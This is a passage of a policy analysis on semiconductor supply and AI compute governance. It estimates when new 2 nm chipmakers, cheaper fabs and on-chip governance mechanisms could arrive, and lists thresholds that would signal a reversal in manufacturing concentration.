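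New producers are more likely than cheaper fabs. The chance that a fourth company makes 2 nm-class logic chips in volume is perhaps 35% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, because Rapidus has committed backers and Terafab may license a working process. For volume production in China with Chinese EUV machines, 5% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 seem reasonable. Both could happen without any cost falling.

### Could controls be ready in time?

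Controls that need new hardware take the longest to prepare. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began in early 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of machine, from prototype to commercial product | EUV, 2006–2019 | 13 years |
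| The same machine, from first production model to commercial product | EUV, 2013–2019 | 6 years |
| Improved machine, from first shipment to volume use | High-NA EUV, 2023–2026 | About 3 years |
| Fab, from groundbreaking to volume output | TSMC's first in Arizona, 2021–2024 | About 3.5 years |
| On-chip mechanisms, from start of development to wide use | Estimate by Aarne and colleagues | 5.5–8 years |
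| Allied equipment controls, after a law passes | Deadline in the MATCH Act | 150–240 days |

A technology that has only a prototype today and develops as slowly as EUV did would reach the market around 2040, well after the mechanisms could be in place. A machine ready for production today would leave about six years to put them in place, enough for the fastest schedule in Aarne and colleagues' estimate but not for the slowest. A fab that used existing machines and a licensed process could start production in less than four years, before the mechanisms were widespread.

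On-chip mechanisms are slow to introduce because they take time to design and test, even though they need little silicon. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A faster option is to adapt the counters that H100s already use to track their own operations. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the easiest for an owner to defeat, so it suits domestic rules for cooperative companies better than a treaty between rivals.

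Growth in the number of chips would help with deployment. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of *r* each year and nobody retires old chips, the share without the mechanism after *t* years is

*1 ÷ rᵗ*

After four years, 6% of the stock lacks the mechanism if the stock doubles every year, compared with 35% if it grows by 30% a year. A slump in demand would therefore delay this control and might also make fabs cheaper.

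All these schedules assume that the chip designers take part. Ansari argues that governments must introduce the mechanisms before manufacturing spreads, because they may lose the leverage to require them afterwards. For Chinese chips, that opportunity has largely passed, since Huawei already designs its own accelerators and SMIC makes them. Governments could still use the years before a reversal to introduce the mechanisms in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies.

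### How AI timelines change the answer

If the most consequential AI systems arrive by about 2030, cheaper fabs will come too late to affect who builds those systems first. A fab that broke ground in early 2027 and kept to TSMC's pace in Arizona would reach volume output in mid-2030. The first systems would therefore run almost entirely on chips from fabs that exist or are under construction today. On-chip mechanisms that need years of development would also arrive too late. Governments would have to rely on export controls, inspections and reporting by data centres.

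Growth in the computing power used to train frontier models gives some support to short timelines. Ansari cites figures that this computing power doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by 256. But computing power is an input, and models' abilities may not grow as fast. The memory shortage could also slow the growth in computing power.

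Cheaper fabs in the 2030s could still help latecomers copy the first systems. But if training methods keep improving at their recent pace, a latecomer might by then need too few chips to justify building a fab, unless it wanted to run a system at very large scale.

AI could also make the historical record a poor guide by speeding up the engineering. Suppose a share *w* of a project's time consists of physical work that AI cannot hurry, such as waiting for wafers, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. The project then takes

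*original time × (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)*

If half of the 13 years EUV took was physical work and AI had done the other half ten times faster, the machine would have taken about seven years. If three quarters was physical work, it would have taken ten. TSMC claims a time saving of more than 20%, which is evidence for a smaller effect than either.

AI would speed up established firms as well. X-ray lithography lost because optical machines kept improving while X-ray developers worked through their problems, and a start-up with AI engineers would face an ASML that had them too. Faster engineering might therefore shorten delays without changing who wins. It could also speed up the development of on-chip mechanisms, but it would speed up their deployment or treaty negotiations much less.

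Ansari warns that if training across distant sites keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade. Data-centre reporting and other controls that depend least on the number of chipmakers could then weaken at about the time new chipmakers appear.

### Signs that a reversal has begun

Investment rounds, published images and launch dates are poor evidence of progress, as the history of nanoimprint shows. The events below are better evidence because they would be harder to produce without it. Their thresholds are judgement calls, set high enough to exclude demonstrations and short gluts.

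| Sign | Threshold | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A new printing machine works in production | A chipmaker other than its inventor exposes 60 wafers an hour for three months, with overlay of 1.2 nm or less between two machines | Cheaper lithography is a few years away |
| Leading-edge capacity gets cheaper | Two complete fabs in a row cost less than $0.95 billion per thousand monthly wafer starts, in 2026 dollars | The price per unit of capacity has turned |
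| Older capacity gets cheaper | The real price of 7 nm wafers falls by 30% in three years while fabs run above 80% of capacity | The fixed-capability cost is falling |
| A newcomer learns to manufacture | Rapidus or another new firm sells 5,000 wafers a month of 2 nm-class chips by the end of 2029 | Know-how is becoming easier to acquire |
| Chinese machines spread | A fab outside China orders ten Chinese lithography machines suitable for 7 nm chips | Equipment controls are losing their hold |
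| Memory supply widens | A fourth company earns 10% of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory | The largest remaining entry cost may fall |

The 60-wafer threshold is just above 56 wafers an hour, the speed at which a $40 million machine would have a lower capital cost per wafer than an EUV machine, even after ASML's planned increase in speed. The condition that fabs are busy matters because prices also fall when demand collapses, and such a fall may reverse within a few years.

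Some of these signs would appear too late to put the slowest controls in place. EUV would have passed a test like the first one sometime between its first production machine in 2013 and the first products made with it in 2019, giving at most six years' warning. That is ample time to write new equipment rules and probably enough to expand a registry. On-chip mechanisms could take eight years, so a government that wants them in most chips by 2035 would have to start in 2027, before it knows whether any of the signs will appear.
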